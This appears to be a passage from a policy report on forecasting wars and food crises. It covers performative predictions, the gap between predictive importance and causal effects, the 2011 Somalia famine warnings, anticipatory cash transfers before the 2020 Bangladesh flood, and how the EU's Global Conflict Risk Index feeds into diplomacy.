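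A performative forecast can still be accurate if it allows for people's response. Suppose that 40% of a group of similar countries would go to war without help, and that donors reduce the risk by 6 percentage points for every 10 points of forecast risk. If the forecast is 40%, donors cut the actual risk to 16%. If the modellers retrain on that result and forecast 16%, donors do less and the risk rises to about 30%. A forecast of 30% then leads donors to cut it to 22%. With each retraining the swings shrink, and the forecast settles at 25%, where donors cut the risk by 15 points and the actual risk matches the forecast.

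This 25% is the stable point, a forecast that remains accurate after people have acted on it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point under certain conditions, including that the outcome doesn't respond too strongly to the forecast. If donors cut the risk by 12 points for every 10 points of forecast risk, a forecast of 40% would lead them to eliminate the risk. The next forecast would be zero, donors would do nothing, and the risk would return to 40%.

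A stable point may not be a good outcome. At 25% the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but more countries go to war than after the inaccurate forecast of 40%, so accuracy alone can't show which policy is best. This doesn't justify exaggerating the danger, because donors would pay for more help and might stop believing the forecasts. A stable point may not even be the most accurate option. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which searching for one leads to the model with the largest error.

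If a government acts whenever a forecast passes a fixed threshold, there may be no single forecast that stays correct once the government has responded to it. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and acting lowers a country's risk from 12% to 6%. Any forecast above 10% will be too high, because the government will act and the risk will fall to 6%, while anything lower will be too low, because the government will do nothing and the risk will stay at 12%. The government needs two forecasts, one of the risk if it acts and one of the risk if it doesn't, and the difference between them is the causal effect of acting.

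### Accurate models that do harm

A model can also become more accurate because people used it badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. The hospital predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows and reserves treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

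Some invented numbers show how this could improve the model's score. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Six-month survival, slow-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours | 20% | 60% | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the forecast now separates the two groups better. An aid agency could make the same mistake if it withdrew mediators from the countries with the worst forecasts, believing that nothing could help them. More of those countries would go to war, and the forecasts would look more accurate.

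The harm can also continue after better treatments appear. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If artificial lungs improve, a hospital following the rule won't discover that it could now save some of these patients, because it never gives them one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes have made no difference to the outcome. In the example with donors, the calibrated forecast is 40% before anyone acts on it and 25% afterwards. A government that wants a warning system to prevent wars should therefore expect the system's original probabilities to become too high.

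The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, if doctors used to treat no one and now treat high-risk patients, a falling AUC is a sign that the treatment helps. With real conflicts, accuracy may also fall because the causes of war have changed or the model was already poor, so a government can't take a falling AUC as proof that prevention worked.

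### Evaluating forecasts that people act on

To separate these explanations, evaluators need a record of who in government saw each forecast, what they did in response and when, and what they would have done without it. Officials should write down that last item before they see the forecast, because they may remember it differently later. Conflict datasets record deaths in much more detail than diplomacy. Mueller and Rauh suggest that data on state visits, aid, peacekeeping and UN resolutions could help separate the effects of different policies.

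Records alone don't solve the problem of hidden differences, because officials choose where to act. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a randomised trial that gives the model's forecasts to some doctors but not others and measures success by patients' outcomes. A foreign ministry could similarly give forecasts to its regional teams in a random order, using the teams still waiting as the comparison group.

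Such a trial would measure the value of giving officials the forecast. To learn whether mediation works, the ministry would have to randomise mediation itself among cases with similar forecasts. This might be reasonable if it has too few mediators for every country near the threshold, but it could hardly withhold them from a country on the brink of war for an experiment. Mueller and Rauh add that outside help may work best when local people ask for it, in which case governments would learn little about the help they normally give from studying help assigned at random.

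Wars are also too rare for a simple trial of whether an action prevents them. Suppose an action reduces the annual risk of war from 10% to 7.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need about 2,000 country-years with the action and 2,000 without it. Mueller and colleagues count 34 countries at high risk, so even a trial that included all of them would take more than a century. Researchers could get results much sooner by comparing hundreds of districts and counting violent incidents instead of wars. However, a programme that reduces local clashes might do nothing to prevent a national war.

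## Food-crisis forecasts: why the best predictors are not the best levers

Wars are too rare for most tests of what prevents them, but food crises affect hundreds of districts every year. Researchers can therefore use the same records to study both what predicts a crisis and what causes one, as Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) did in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. Food price levels contributed most to their forecasts but had no detectable effect on the risk of a crisis, whereas conflict events contributed very little to the forecasts but had some of the largest effects.

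### How analysts classify hunger

The forecasts use a five-phase scale of acute food insecurity: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. In a crisis, households eat too little, or get enough only through damaging steps such as selling the tools or animals they need to make a living. According to FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, an area is in crisis if at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. Famine also requires extreme levels of malnutrition and death.

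Two systems apply this scale. IPC/CH combines the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification with its West African counterpart, the Cadre Harmonisé, and requires analysts from several organisations to agree on the phase. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) makes its own assessment. In both systems, analysts weigh evidence such as household surveys, prices and rainfall, so the phase depends partly on their judgement.

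The phase also depends on aid. FEWS NET puts an exclamation mark on its maps where an area would probably be at least one phase worse without aid. A forecast of "stressed" may therefore be correct only because food aid is arriving, just as the forecasts for pneumonia patients with asthma were correct only because those patients received intensive care.

Errors in the classifications carry over to any model that learns from them. A study in *Nature Food* found that the assessments systematically underestimate hunger, according to a summary by UC Santa Barbara. They also rest on less and less evidence. The World Bank reports that in March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could support their classification with newly collected data.

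### Forecasting three to nine months ahead

Machefer and colleagues assembled monthly data on 83 variables for districts in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. The variables cover weather and crops, conflict, the economy, disasters, population and how households cope with hunger. The food-insecurity classifications cover far fewer countries and years, with IPC/CH phases available for 49 countries since 2017 and FEWS NET phases for 28 since 2011.

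The researchers tried six kinds of model, from logistic regression to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to work with tables of data. Each model forecast whether a district would be in crisis or worse in three, six or nine months. The researchers scored the models on four months at a time, in a rolling test like the one for ConflictForecast, and used only earlier data to train them and choose their settings. However, they had filled gaps in the price records using data from the whole period, so a little information from the future may have leaked into the forecasts.

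Three months ahead, TabPFN classified 87% of cases correctly under IPC/CH, compared with 84% for a forecast that repeated the latest known classification. Under FEWS NET, both were right 90% of the time. TabPFN's advantage was clearer when the researchers scored its probabilities, but they note that this comparison favours the models, since a repeated classification is always a yes or no. The forecasts were about as good at nine months as at three. They also stayed fairly accurate without the latest classification, which makes them useful where no recent assessment exists.

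The models did poorly at forecasting emergencies, and when a district would enter a crisis or its crisis would worsen, because these events were too rare in the data. An agency that already knows which districts are in crisis would probably find those forecasts the most useful.

Results also varied greatly between countries. The table shows the PR-AUC, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, for a model built from decision trees. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of cases in crisis, so that share is the baseline for each score.

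| Country and system | Share of cases in crisis | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen, FEWS NET | 96% | 0.995 |
| Afghanistan, IPC/CH | 91% | 0.96 |
| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 29% | 0.40 |
| Liberia, IPC/CH | 14% | 0.13 |
| Malawi, FEWS NET | 10% | 0.19 |
| Nigeria, IPC/CH | 9% | 0.43 |
| Kenya, FEWS NET | 9% | 0.81 |

The model's score for Yemen is nearly perfect, but a forecaster who always predicted a crisis there would have been right 96% of the time. In Liberia the model was no better than guessing. Machefer and colleagues attribute the differences between countries mainly to how common crises are. That explanation fits Afghanistan, but crises were about equally common in Kenya and Malawi, and the model did far better in Kenya. An agency can therefore learn little from the pooled score of almost 0.9 about how far to trust a forecast for a particular country.

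### Estimating the effect of a shock

To estimate causes, the researchers defined shocks relative to each district's own history. A month counts as a conflict shock if it has at least one standard deviation more violent events than is normal for that district. A rainfall shock is a similarly large shortfall. Comparing each district with itself removes many of the lasting differences between districts that affect their risk of crisis, such as wealth. The outcome is whether the district is in crisis or worse three months later.

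Shocks often arrive together, so the researchers also adjusted for other things that might cause both the shock and the crisis. They drew a diagram of what affects what and used it to choose the adjustments for each variable. For food prices, for instance, they adjusted for conflict, weather and GDP. They didn't adjust for conflict for drought, because drought may cause hunger partly by causing fighting, and the adjustment would have removed that part of the effect.

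The estimate combines a crisis model, which predicts how likely a crisis is with and without the shock, and a shock model, which predicts how likely the shock was. Suppose 100 district-months look alike in the data, and 20 of them had a shock. Crises followed 8 of those 20 (40%) and 24 of the other 80 (30%), so the effect is 10 percentage points. If the crisis model wrongly predicts 30% in both situations, it estimates no effect. But it predicted 6 crises after the shocks, and there were 8. The shock model gives each district-month a one-in-five chance of a shock, so the method multiplies the 2 extra crises by five. That adds 10 crises per 100 district-months, which corrects the estimate to 10 percentage points. If the crisis model had been right, there would have been no average error to correct, so a mistake in the shock model would have done no harm.

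Statisticians call such a method doubly robust, because the estimate is valid if either model is right. It doesn't protect against a common cause that is missing from the data, since both models would then be wrong.

### Predictors and effects side by side

The table compares some variables' importance in the forecasts with their estimated effects. Importance is the average size of a variable's SHAP values, which measure how much it moved the forecasts. It is scaled so that a typical input scores about 1. The effects are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

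| Variable | Importance | Effect under IPC/CH | Effect under FEWS NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-price level | 2.71 | None detected (−0.5 to 1.4) | Not identifiable |
| INFORM index of disaster risk | 2.05 | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |
| Rainfall deficit | 1.63 | +1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) | None detected (−0.3 to 1.3) |
| Number of people displaced by conflict | 0.88 | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |
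| Food-price spike | 0.59 | +1.0 (0.1 to 1.8) | None detected (−0.4 to 0.9) |
| Soil-moisture deficit | 0.41 | +2.2 (0.9 to 3.4) | +2.4 (1.6 to 3.2) |
| Conflict events (ACLED) | 0.35 | +1.7 (0.8 to 2.6) | +2.1 (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Drought events | 0.24 | None detected (−0.1 to 4.8) | +4.6 (3.2 to 6.0) |
| Conflict events (UCDP) | 0.16 | +4.9 (3.1 to 6.8) | +3.4 (2.3 to 4.7) |

The conflict results are the most consistent, since they appear in both classification systems and with two records of violence. UCDP includes only events in which someone died, whereas ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, also includes events without deaths, which may be why the effects estimated with it are smaller. Machefer and colleagues find that prediction and cause agree only for weather. Rainfall is a strong predictor and, under IPC/CH, also a cause. Its effect disappears under FEWS NET, but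 dry soil raises the risk in both systems. Severe rainfall shortfalls mattered, but ordinary variation had no detectable effect.

"None detected" and "not identifiable" mean different things. The data on displaced people are national and yearly, so once the researchers had adjusted for country and year, they had almost no variation left to compare. This method could not distinguish a very large effect of displacement from no effect. An official who read the missing result as zero might cut help for displaced people for no reason.

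The result for food prices is also almost uninformative. For 89% of the observations under IPC/CH, the model estimated the probability of a high-price month as close to either 0 or 1, which leaves few comparable months with and without high prices. The researchers treat an effect as not identifiable when that share reaches 95%, as it did for food prices under FEWS NET. The interval under IPC/CH also includes effects of up to 1.4 points, more than the estimate for price spikes. It is therefore safer to conclude that the effect of high prices is unknown than that high prices are harmless.

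Machefer and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away each result. For ACLED events under IPC/CH, it would only have to make both unusual violence and a food crisis about 1.25 times as likely. The collapse of a local administration could easily have that effect. The researchers call their estimates moderately robust, which seems too strong a claim for the conflict results. The weather results are more believable, because hardly anything that happens in a district can change its rainfall.

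Analysts also look at rainfall, prices and violence when they choose a phase, so some of the estimated effect may be on their judgement rather than on what people eat.

### Why importance is a poor guide to priorities

Machefer and colleagues acknowledge that the two columns differ partly because they measure different things. Importance is high for variables that separate places usually in crisis from places that seldom are, and a stable variable such as a risk index does that well. The causal estimates use only changes within a place, so they ignore stable differences. Importance is also averaged over many forecasts, while an effect is the difference made by one shock, so a rare event can be devastating where it happens and still have low average importance.

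A cause can also look less important than it is when its consequences are credited with its effect, as bad government did in the earlier example of 1,000 districts. *FADO* (2026), which introduces a method for ranking inputs by their causal effects, shows with simulated data that SHAP values can understate a cause in this way. Something similar may happen here if fighting drives people from their homes and the model detects the fighting through the number of displaced people.

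The SHAP software's documentation warns against using SHAP values to decide what to change. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues invented a company that wants to keep its subscribers. Advertising spending was among the three best predictors of renewal, although they had built the data so that advertising had no effect. The company advertised most to people who used the product a lot, and those people tended to renew anyway. Customers who reported more bugs were also more likely to renew, because they needed the product more. Nobody would conclude from this that adding bugs increases renewals, but a manager could easily believe that advertising does.

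*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that misreadings of this kind are common in published research, and they would be harmful in a food crisis. Weather and crop variables had the largest SHAP values in Ukraine, a result Machefer and colleagues link to wartime damage to farmland. A donor who treated the ranking as a list of priorities might pay for drought-resistant seed even though the country's fields are mined.

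Development agencies already use similar rankings. The World Bank's *How AI and machine learning can predict and explain social risks* describes a model of conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The factors most closely associated with its forecasts included online sentiment about land and mining, the price of sugar and the volume of copper exports. The article calls such factors "drivers", while the Bank's paper on the same models, *AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation* (Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues, 2026), uses the more careful term "associated factors". The article also says the model is informing the nature, timing and location of the Bank's projects. Forecasts can properly guide timing and location, but the association with sugar prices doesn't show that cheaper sugar would prevent violence, so it is a weak basis for deciding what a project should do.

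### Causes that an aid agency cannot change

Machefer and colleagues describe conflict events, price spikes and weather shocks as "actionable", but an aid agency usually can't use these causes of hunger as levers. Governments can sometimes stabilise prices and mediators can sometimes stop the fighting, but the agency can rarely do either, and nobody can control the weather.

The effects are also small. An increase of 1.9 points means about one additional crisis for every 50 rainfall shocks, and 4.9 points means about one for every 20 conflict shocks. An agency that responded to every shock would mostly help districts that would have been in crisis without the shock or would avoid one despite it. That might still be worthwhile, because a shock can cause a lot of suffering without changing a district's phase. If the share of people in crisis rises from 25% to 50%, the estimate doesn't change,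 because the district was already classified as in crisis.

A lever can work without being a cause of the problem. Aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them, and food helps hungry people whether drought or war made them hungry. Neither column of the table includes food aid or cash, so the study can't show which kind of help works best or where.

In *Credit Access Is Associated with Improved Food Security in the Horn*, Cerdà-Bautista, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied access to credit in Somalia, which an agency could expand. They compared 56 districts from 2015 to 2022 and adjusted for prices, harvests, conflict deaths, displacement and money sent from abroad. Greater access was associated with a 2% reduction in acute food insecurity across the population, at a time when an average of 16% of people were in crisis. But shopkeepers and lenders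 may give more credit where they expect people to recover, so the association doesn't establish that expanding credit would reduce food insecurity.

The same effect may also vary from place to place. *Climate Variability Modulates the Impact of Price Spikes on Food Insecurity* (Cerdà-Bautista, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group, covered 222 regions of sub-Saharan Africa. Its outcome was the share of people resorting to crisis-level measures to get food, which doesn't depend on analysts choosing a phase. A price spike raised that share by 5.4 percentage points the next month in regions where El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, tends to damage vegetation. That is about 70,000 more people in crisis in a typical region of 1.3 million. Elsewhere the estimated increase was around 2 points, and the true effect could have been zero. An agency could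 use this to decide where to prepare for a price spike, though most of the differences between the groups of regions could be due to chance.

The best evidence on whether help does the most good where the forecast is worst comes from a randomised experiment in rural Kenya, in which a programme gave cash to randomly chosen villages first. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) used the same facts about each of 4,749 poor households to predict both how poor it would be without the money and how much the money would help. The half with the worst forecasts consumed 45% less per person than the half expected to benefit most, but the cash raised consumption 64% more in the half expected to benefit most. Households headed by middle-aged adults were more likely to be in that half, while those headed by the young or the old were more likely to be among the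 poorest.

In the version published in 2025, Haushofer and colleagues conclude that giving cash only to the poorest is hard to justify unless a government cares far more about the poor than economists usually assume. Hunger may be an exception, because the poorest households gained more from the cash on a survey index of food security. The researchers suspect this is partly because these households were smaller, so each person's share of the money was larger. On total food spending, the poorest again gained less. An agency would therefore have to decide whether it wants to raise incomes or prevent hunger, and how to measure hunger, before it could say which households its money helps most.

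## Somalia and Bangladesh: acting on warnings with relief and pre-arranged money

A relief agency can act on a forecast without knowing why a crisis is coming, if its help works and the money arrives in time. In Somalia in 2010 and 2011, analysts warned of famine for months, but donors did little until it had begun. In Bangladesh in 2020, UN agencies had agreed in advance to release cash if a flood was forecast, and thousands of poor households received it before the water peaked.

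### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

According to Michigan Public (2025), the US government created FEWS NET in 1985 in response to famine in Ethiopia, and FEWS NET analysts combine information on subjects such as trade and weather. In Somalia, it worked with the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization manages. Between August 2010 and July 2011, the two gave donors and aid agencies 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings, according to *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012).

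The warnings became more specific as the drought went on. ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, describes a call in December 2010 for "preemptive action" to protect people's livelihoods. On 15 March 2011, FEWS NET warned that parts of southern Somalia could suffer famine if the coming rains were very poor, and that even average rains would leave food critically short until May or June. The rains failed, and on 20 July the UN declared famine in two regions. It added four more over the next two months.

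Donors had given $309 million to the UN's 2011 appeal for Somalia by the day of the famine declaration, and they gave another $316 million in the following month. Because the definition of famine includes a high death rate, waiting for a declaration meant waiting until many people had died.

*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates that the emergency killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. The dead made up nearly 5% of the population of the affected regions, and the children among them made up 10% of the regions' under-fives. From May 2011 the emergency killed more than 20,000 people a month, so the toll had probably passed 50,000 before the UN declared a famine.

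These figures depend on an estimate of how many people would have died anyway. Somalia had no systematic register of deaths, so Checchi and Robinson estimated mortality using 205 household surveys and a statistical model. They then used the model to predict deaths if a day's wages had continued to buy as much food as before and there had been no epidemics linked to malnutrition. Two other ways of estimating ordinary mortality, in which they had less confidence, gave totals as low as 143,000. FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* notes that the study didn't evaluate the humanitarian response. The study therefore can't show how many lives earlier aid would have saved.

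### Why donors waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning systems. Officials expected blame if they paid to respond to a crisis that never came, but little credit for averting one. They would also have struggled to prove that they had averted a crisis, because successful prevention looks like a false alarm. In many areas of Somalia, malnutrition was always above the emergency threshold. One aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year", which made it harder for donors to recognise an exceptional year.

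Bailey thinks politics mattered more. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist group at war with the Western-backed government, controlled the famine areas. Seal and Bailey (2013) report in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that funding for the south and centre of the country fell by half between 2008 and 2011, as the United States tried to keep aid away from the group. Aid workers also feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had withdrawn in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and allegations that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Agencies didn't increase their funding appeal before the famine because they thought donors would refuse.

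The agencies also disagreed about what to provide. *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013) reports that WFP argued for food instead of cash even after it had left the area. WFP's country offices received a margin on the value of the food they delivered, which gave them a reason to prefer food. The disagreement lasted until famine was declared. The agencies could help without first settling what was causing the famine, but they had to judge which kind of help would work.

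Seal and Bailey list five things agencies need to respond in time: presence in the area, access to the people in need, operational capacity, funding and legal protection. A more accurate forecast would not have provided any of them. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) similarly concludes that preventable emergencies will probably continue without incentives for early action, however good the warnings are.

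### Faster responses in 2012 and 2017

A weaker warning can still bring a fast response, as it did in the Sahel food crisis of 2012. FEWS NET expected the worst-affected areas there to reach the crisis phase, two phases short of famine, but donors pledged money so quickly that one aid worker worried the agencies hadn't asked for enough. Bailey attributes the speed mainly to shame over Somalia.

The 2011 drought also hit Ethiopia, where the government and donors had a programme that regularly gave food or cash to millions of poor people. A fund set up beforehand let them extend it to about three million more. The programme's staff and lists of recipients were already in place when the warnings came. This doesn't explain the whole difference from Somalia, because Ethiopia also had better relations with donors than al-Shabaab did.

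In February 2017, the UN warned that Somalia again faced famine, as Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) reported. This time donors and agencies expanded aid within months, and the UN did not declare a famine. Better warnings probably do not explain the faster response, since the 2011 warnings had also been timely and explicit. Donors remembered 2011, Somalia now had an internationally recognised federal government, and agencies had more experience of sending cash by phone. The warning was probably necessary for the faster response, but these changes made donors more willing and agencies more able to act on it. The absence of a famine declaration does not prove that aid prevented a famine, because the drought and the fighting differed from those of 2011.

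### Cash before the flood

Anticipatory action means releasing aid or protection on a forecast, before the crisis peaks. It is meant to make the response depend less on shame or politics. The parties usually agree in advance on a trigger, a plan for what each agency will do, and a source of money. Officials therefore make the difficult decision months earlier, and only have to carry it out once a forecast reaches the trigger.

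Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, studied an early test on the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. The plan had two triggers. The first was a forecast, made about ten days ahead, that the river had a more than 50% chance of exceeding its one-in-five-year flow for three consecutive days. When forecasts reached that point on 4 July 2020, WFP began telephoning households on existing aid lists to check their details, without telling them that a flood was coming. The second trigger was a five-day forecast of water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Forecasts reached that level on 11 July, and WFP sent the first payments three days later.

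The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had set the money aside. WFP sent each of 23,434 households 4,500 taka ($53, according to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*), enough for about two weeks' food. Most households received it before the flood peaked in their village, on average about a week before, although WFP sent some payments as late as 30 July. In the previous year's flood, cash from the same fund had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

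WFP had no time to organise a randomised trial, but its choice of payment system created a comparison group. It paid only through bKash, one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile-money companies, so households without an active bKash account received nothing, even if they were on the same lists and lived in the same villages as households that were paid. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded, and compared households within the same village.

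| Outcome | Households without the payment | Estimated effect of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Bought food before the flood | 38% | +4 points |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | −18 points |
| Children had eaten three meals the previous day, about three months later | 80% | +4 points |
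| Life satisfaction from 0 to 10, about three months later | 2.0 | +0.4 |

The effect on going without food is by far the largest, but it is uncertain because it comes from a smaller survey in which people had to recall the flood five months later. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) reported a 36% reduction, whereas the 2026 estimate is 62%. By the time of the later survey, children in households that had not received cash were eating about as often as children in households that had, though adults in the households that received cash still had better diets.

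People with a working account might have been better organised or better connected than their neighbours, in which case they would have coped better even without the payment. The two groups used phones and digital money about equally, but those selected for payment had slightly more schooling. Among people with no schooling, the effects on food and life satisfaction remained similar, but those on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically significant. Pople and colleagues had no data from before the flood, so they couldn't check whether the groups had been equally well off. Some of the gap in life satisfaction may reflect disappointment among people who saw their neighbours receive money.

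The study doesn't establish why the payment helped. The money may have helped households prepare, or its arrival may have alerted them to the flood, since only 60% of the comparison group remembered receiving a warning. If the alert mattered most, a text message could have much of the same effect at far lower cost.

### Early cash against late cash

The comparison households received no WFP payment, so the study measures the benefit of early cash over no cash. It can't show how much of that benefit households would have gained from cash paid a week after the flood. Among households paid on 14 July, each extra day between payment and the local flood peak was associated with slightly better results for children's meals and life satisfaction, but neither association remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The abstract of *The Importance of Being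 Early*, the 2024 draft by Pople, Hill and colleagues, mentioned the benefit of acting a day earlier. The published version describes that result as exploratory, and its title ends with a question mark.

There is little other evidence. Pople and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of payments to Mongolian herders before a severe winter, and two older studies that they consider too small and poorly balanced. They call for direct comparisons between payments made on a forecast and rapid payments after a disaster. An agency could run a randomised trial that pays half of the eligible households before a flood and the other half soon afterwards. All of them would receive the money, so the trial would be easier to justify than one that left some households with nothing.

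The comparison matters because an agency that waits can give its money only to people who really were flooded. Let $p$ be the chance that the crisis happens, and let $V_{\text{early}}$, $V_{\text{late}}$ and $V_{\text{none}}$ be the good that a payment does before a crisis, after one, and when no crisis comes. If the agency can keep unspent money for actual victims, paying early does more good when

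$$p\,V_{\text{early}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{none}} > V_{\text{late}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{V_{\text{late}} - V_{\text{none}}}{V_{\text{early}} - V_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a payment is worth 10 before a crisis and 6 afterwards. The chance of a crisis that justifies acting early then depends on what the help is worth if nothing happens:

| Value if no crisis comes | Example | Act early if the chance is above |
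|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cash for very poor households | 20% |
| 3 | Food that people could mostly have bought themselves | 43% |
| 0 | Temporary shelters that nobody uses | 60% |

Cash suits uncertain forecasts because poor people can use it in any year. If help in an ordinary year does at least as much good as late help in a crisis, the agency should act at any level of risk. Aid workers call such measures "no-regrets" options. Bailey recommends starting with them when the first warnings come and moving to more expensive measures as the danger becomes clearer. Before a drought becomes severe, for example, an agency can buy some of the herders' animals while they are still healthy and fetch a good price, giving the herders money to feed the rest.

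Agencies still have to find out what their help achieves, but they can act on a flood forecast without knowing why the river is rising. In Bangladesh, the forecasts were so accurate that Pople and colleagues expect early payments to be worthwhile even if the money does no good in years without a flood.

### From floods to fighting

Forecasts of violence are much less reliable. In the hypothetical warning system described earlier, 84% of warnings were right just after a conflict had ended, but only 4% were right after two years of peace. Using the values in the table, 84% would be high enough to justify even the shelters, but 4% would be too low to justify the cash. Anticipatory action is therefore better suited to places where fighting keeps returning than to places facing a first war. But if people there need help nearly all the time, a permanent programme like Ethiopia's may serve them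 better than one that starts and stops with each forecast.

Some organisations are trying to extend the method to conflict, including the Food and Agriculture Organization, which is planning a scheme with VIEWS. The Danish Refugee Council uses machine learning to forecast how many people will have to flee their homes, and has tested early aid based on such forecasts. Many other models are further from practical use. *Machine learning for humanitarian forecasting* (Gavrilă, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, reviewed 32 publications. Eighteen presented their models as operational early-warning systems, but many of the 32 lacked transparent testing or thorough error analysis.

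Agencies can use forecasts of displacement to prepare the towns where people are likely to arrive. They can repair wells, stock clinics and register host families without entering the area where an attack may happen.

People can, however, manipulate a trigger based on human behaviour, unlike one based on the water level of the Jamuna. An armed group that expects to profit from aid could drive more people from their homes. Governments may hide a crisis because they fear that a famine would deter investors. Aid organisations have their own reasons to exaggerate. In 2012, the European Commission and at least two large charities spoke of possible famine in the Sahel, although analysts didn't expect one. Automatic payments would strengthen all these incentives by tying money to a particular number. Satellite measurements of rainfall are harder to falsify, but a trigger that used only rainfall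 would miss a famine caused by war.

Aid can also attract violence or fund it. In Somalia, armed groups attacked WFP's staff and took some of its food. Phone payments are less visible than a truck convoy, but an armed group could use a list of recipients to find people to rob. Moving civilians out before an expected attack could save their lives, but could also help an army that wants to empty the area.

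An agency that acts on a forecast of an offensive may appear to be taking sides or passing on military intelligence. Seal and Bailey note that the organisations that kept the best access to al-Shabaab's territory, including the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières, worked largely outside the UN-led system for coordinating aid. That system had links to the government and to the foreign troops fighting al-Shabaab.

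Agreed triggers could make aid more neutral, since the money would follow a rule and not a donor's opinion of whoever controls the territory. Seal and Bailey suggest them for this reason. But donors can refuse to include a hostile area in the agreement, and a trigger provides only one of the five things that agencies lacked in Somalia. If WFP had received the money automatically in March 2011, al-Shabaab would still have banned the agency and its partners would still have feared American law.

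### FEWS NET since 2025

Donors can also stop paying for the warnings. The Trump administration suspended FEWS NET for about six months when it froze foreign aid in early 2025. The system had cost about $64 million the year before, according to Michigan Public (2025). Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency USAID, said the country spent $15 billion on humanitarian aid each year, so FEWS NET's share was less than half a percent. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that the system's management was moving from USAID to the State Department as it resumed work.

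The gaps have continued. FEWS NET issued an alert for Somalia in May 2026, but by August its map showed the country in grey. Its August outlook left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). FEWS NET had not reported on Gaza since the autumn of 2025. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official, accused the administration of not wanting its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. On 31 August it promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September.

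Other systems, including the IPC and WFP's hunger map, can fill some of the gaps. Aid workers told NPR that they valued FEWS NET partly for its detail, which in 2024 had helped them choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains. Gaps in FEWS NET's classifications also leave less data for training and checking forecasting models.

Pre-arranged money remains scarce. Anticipatory frameworks received about 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, a figure that Machefer and colleagues cite. Total aid budgets are also shrinking. In January 2026 the United States froze nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia after accusing Somali officials of seizing food and destroying a warehouse. WFP had been feeding about two million Somalis a month with American help. By August, Konyndyk said, it was feeding 350,000 on half rations, while the UN estimated that 6.5 million were short of food.

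## Germany and the European Union: how forecasts enter government decisions

Foreign ministries can respond to a warning in more ways than relief agencies can, from mediation to trade policy, but they seldom agree in advance how they will act on a forecast. The European Union and Germany both use forecasts in their diplomacy. The EU has published the rules of its process, including how a forecast should get from the model to an embassy. Much less is public about how the German government handles forecasts.

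### From 140 countries to ten

The EU's process starts with the Global Conflict Risk Index, the regression model described earlier. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, revised it in 2022. The index estimates how likely a country is, over the next four years, to have violence that kills at least 25 people in a year, and how intense that violence would be. The risk score is the product of these two estimates, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*.

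Multiplying the probability of conflict by its intensity pushes existing wars to the top of the list. A country certain to have fighting with an intensity of 3 out of 10 scores 3, while a peaceful country with a 10% chance of a war with an intensity of 8 scores only 0.8, although prevention might achieve more there.

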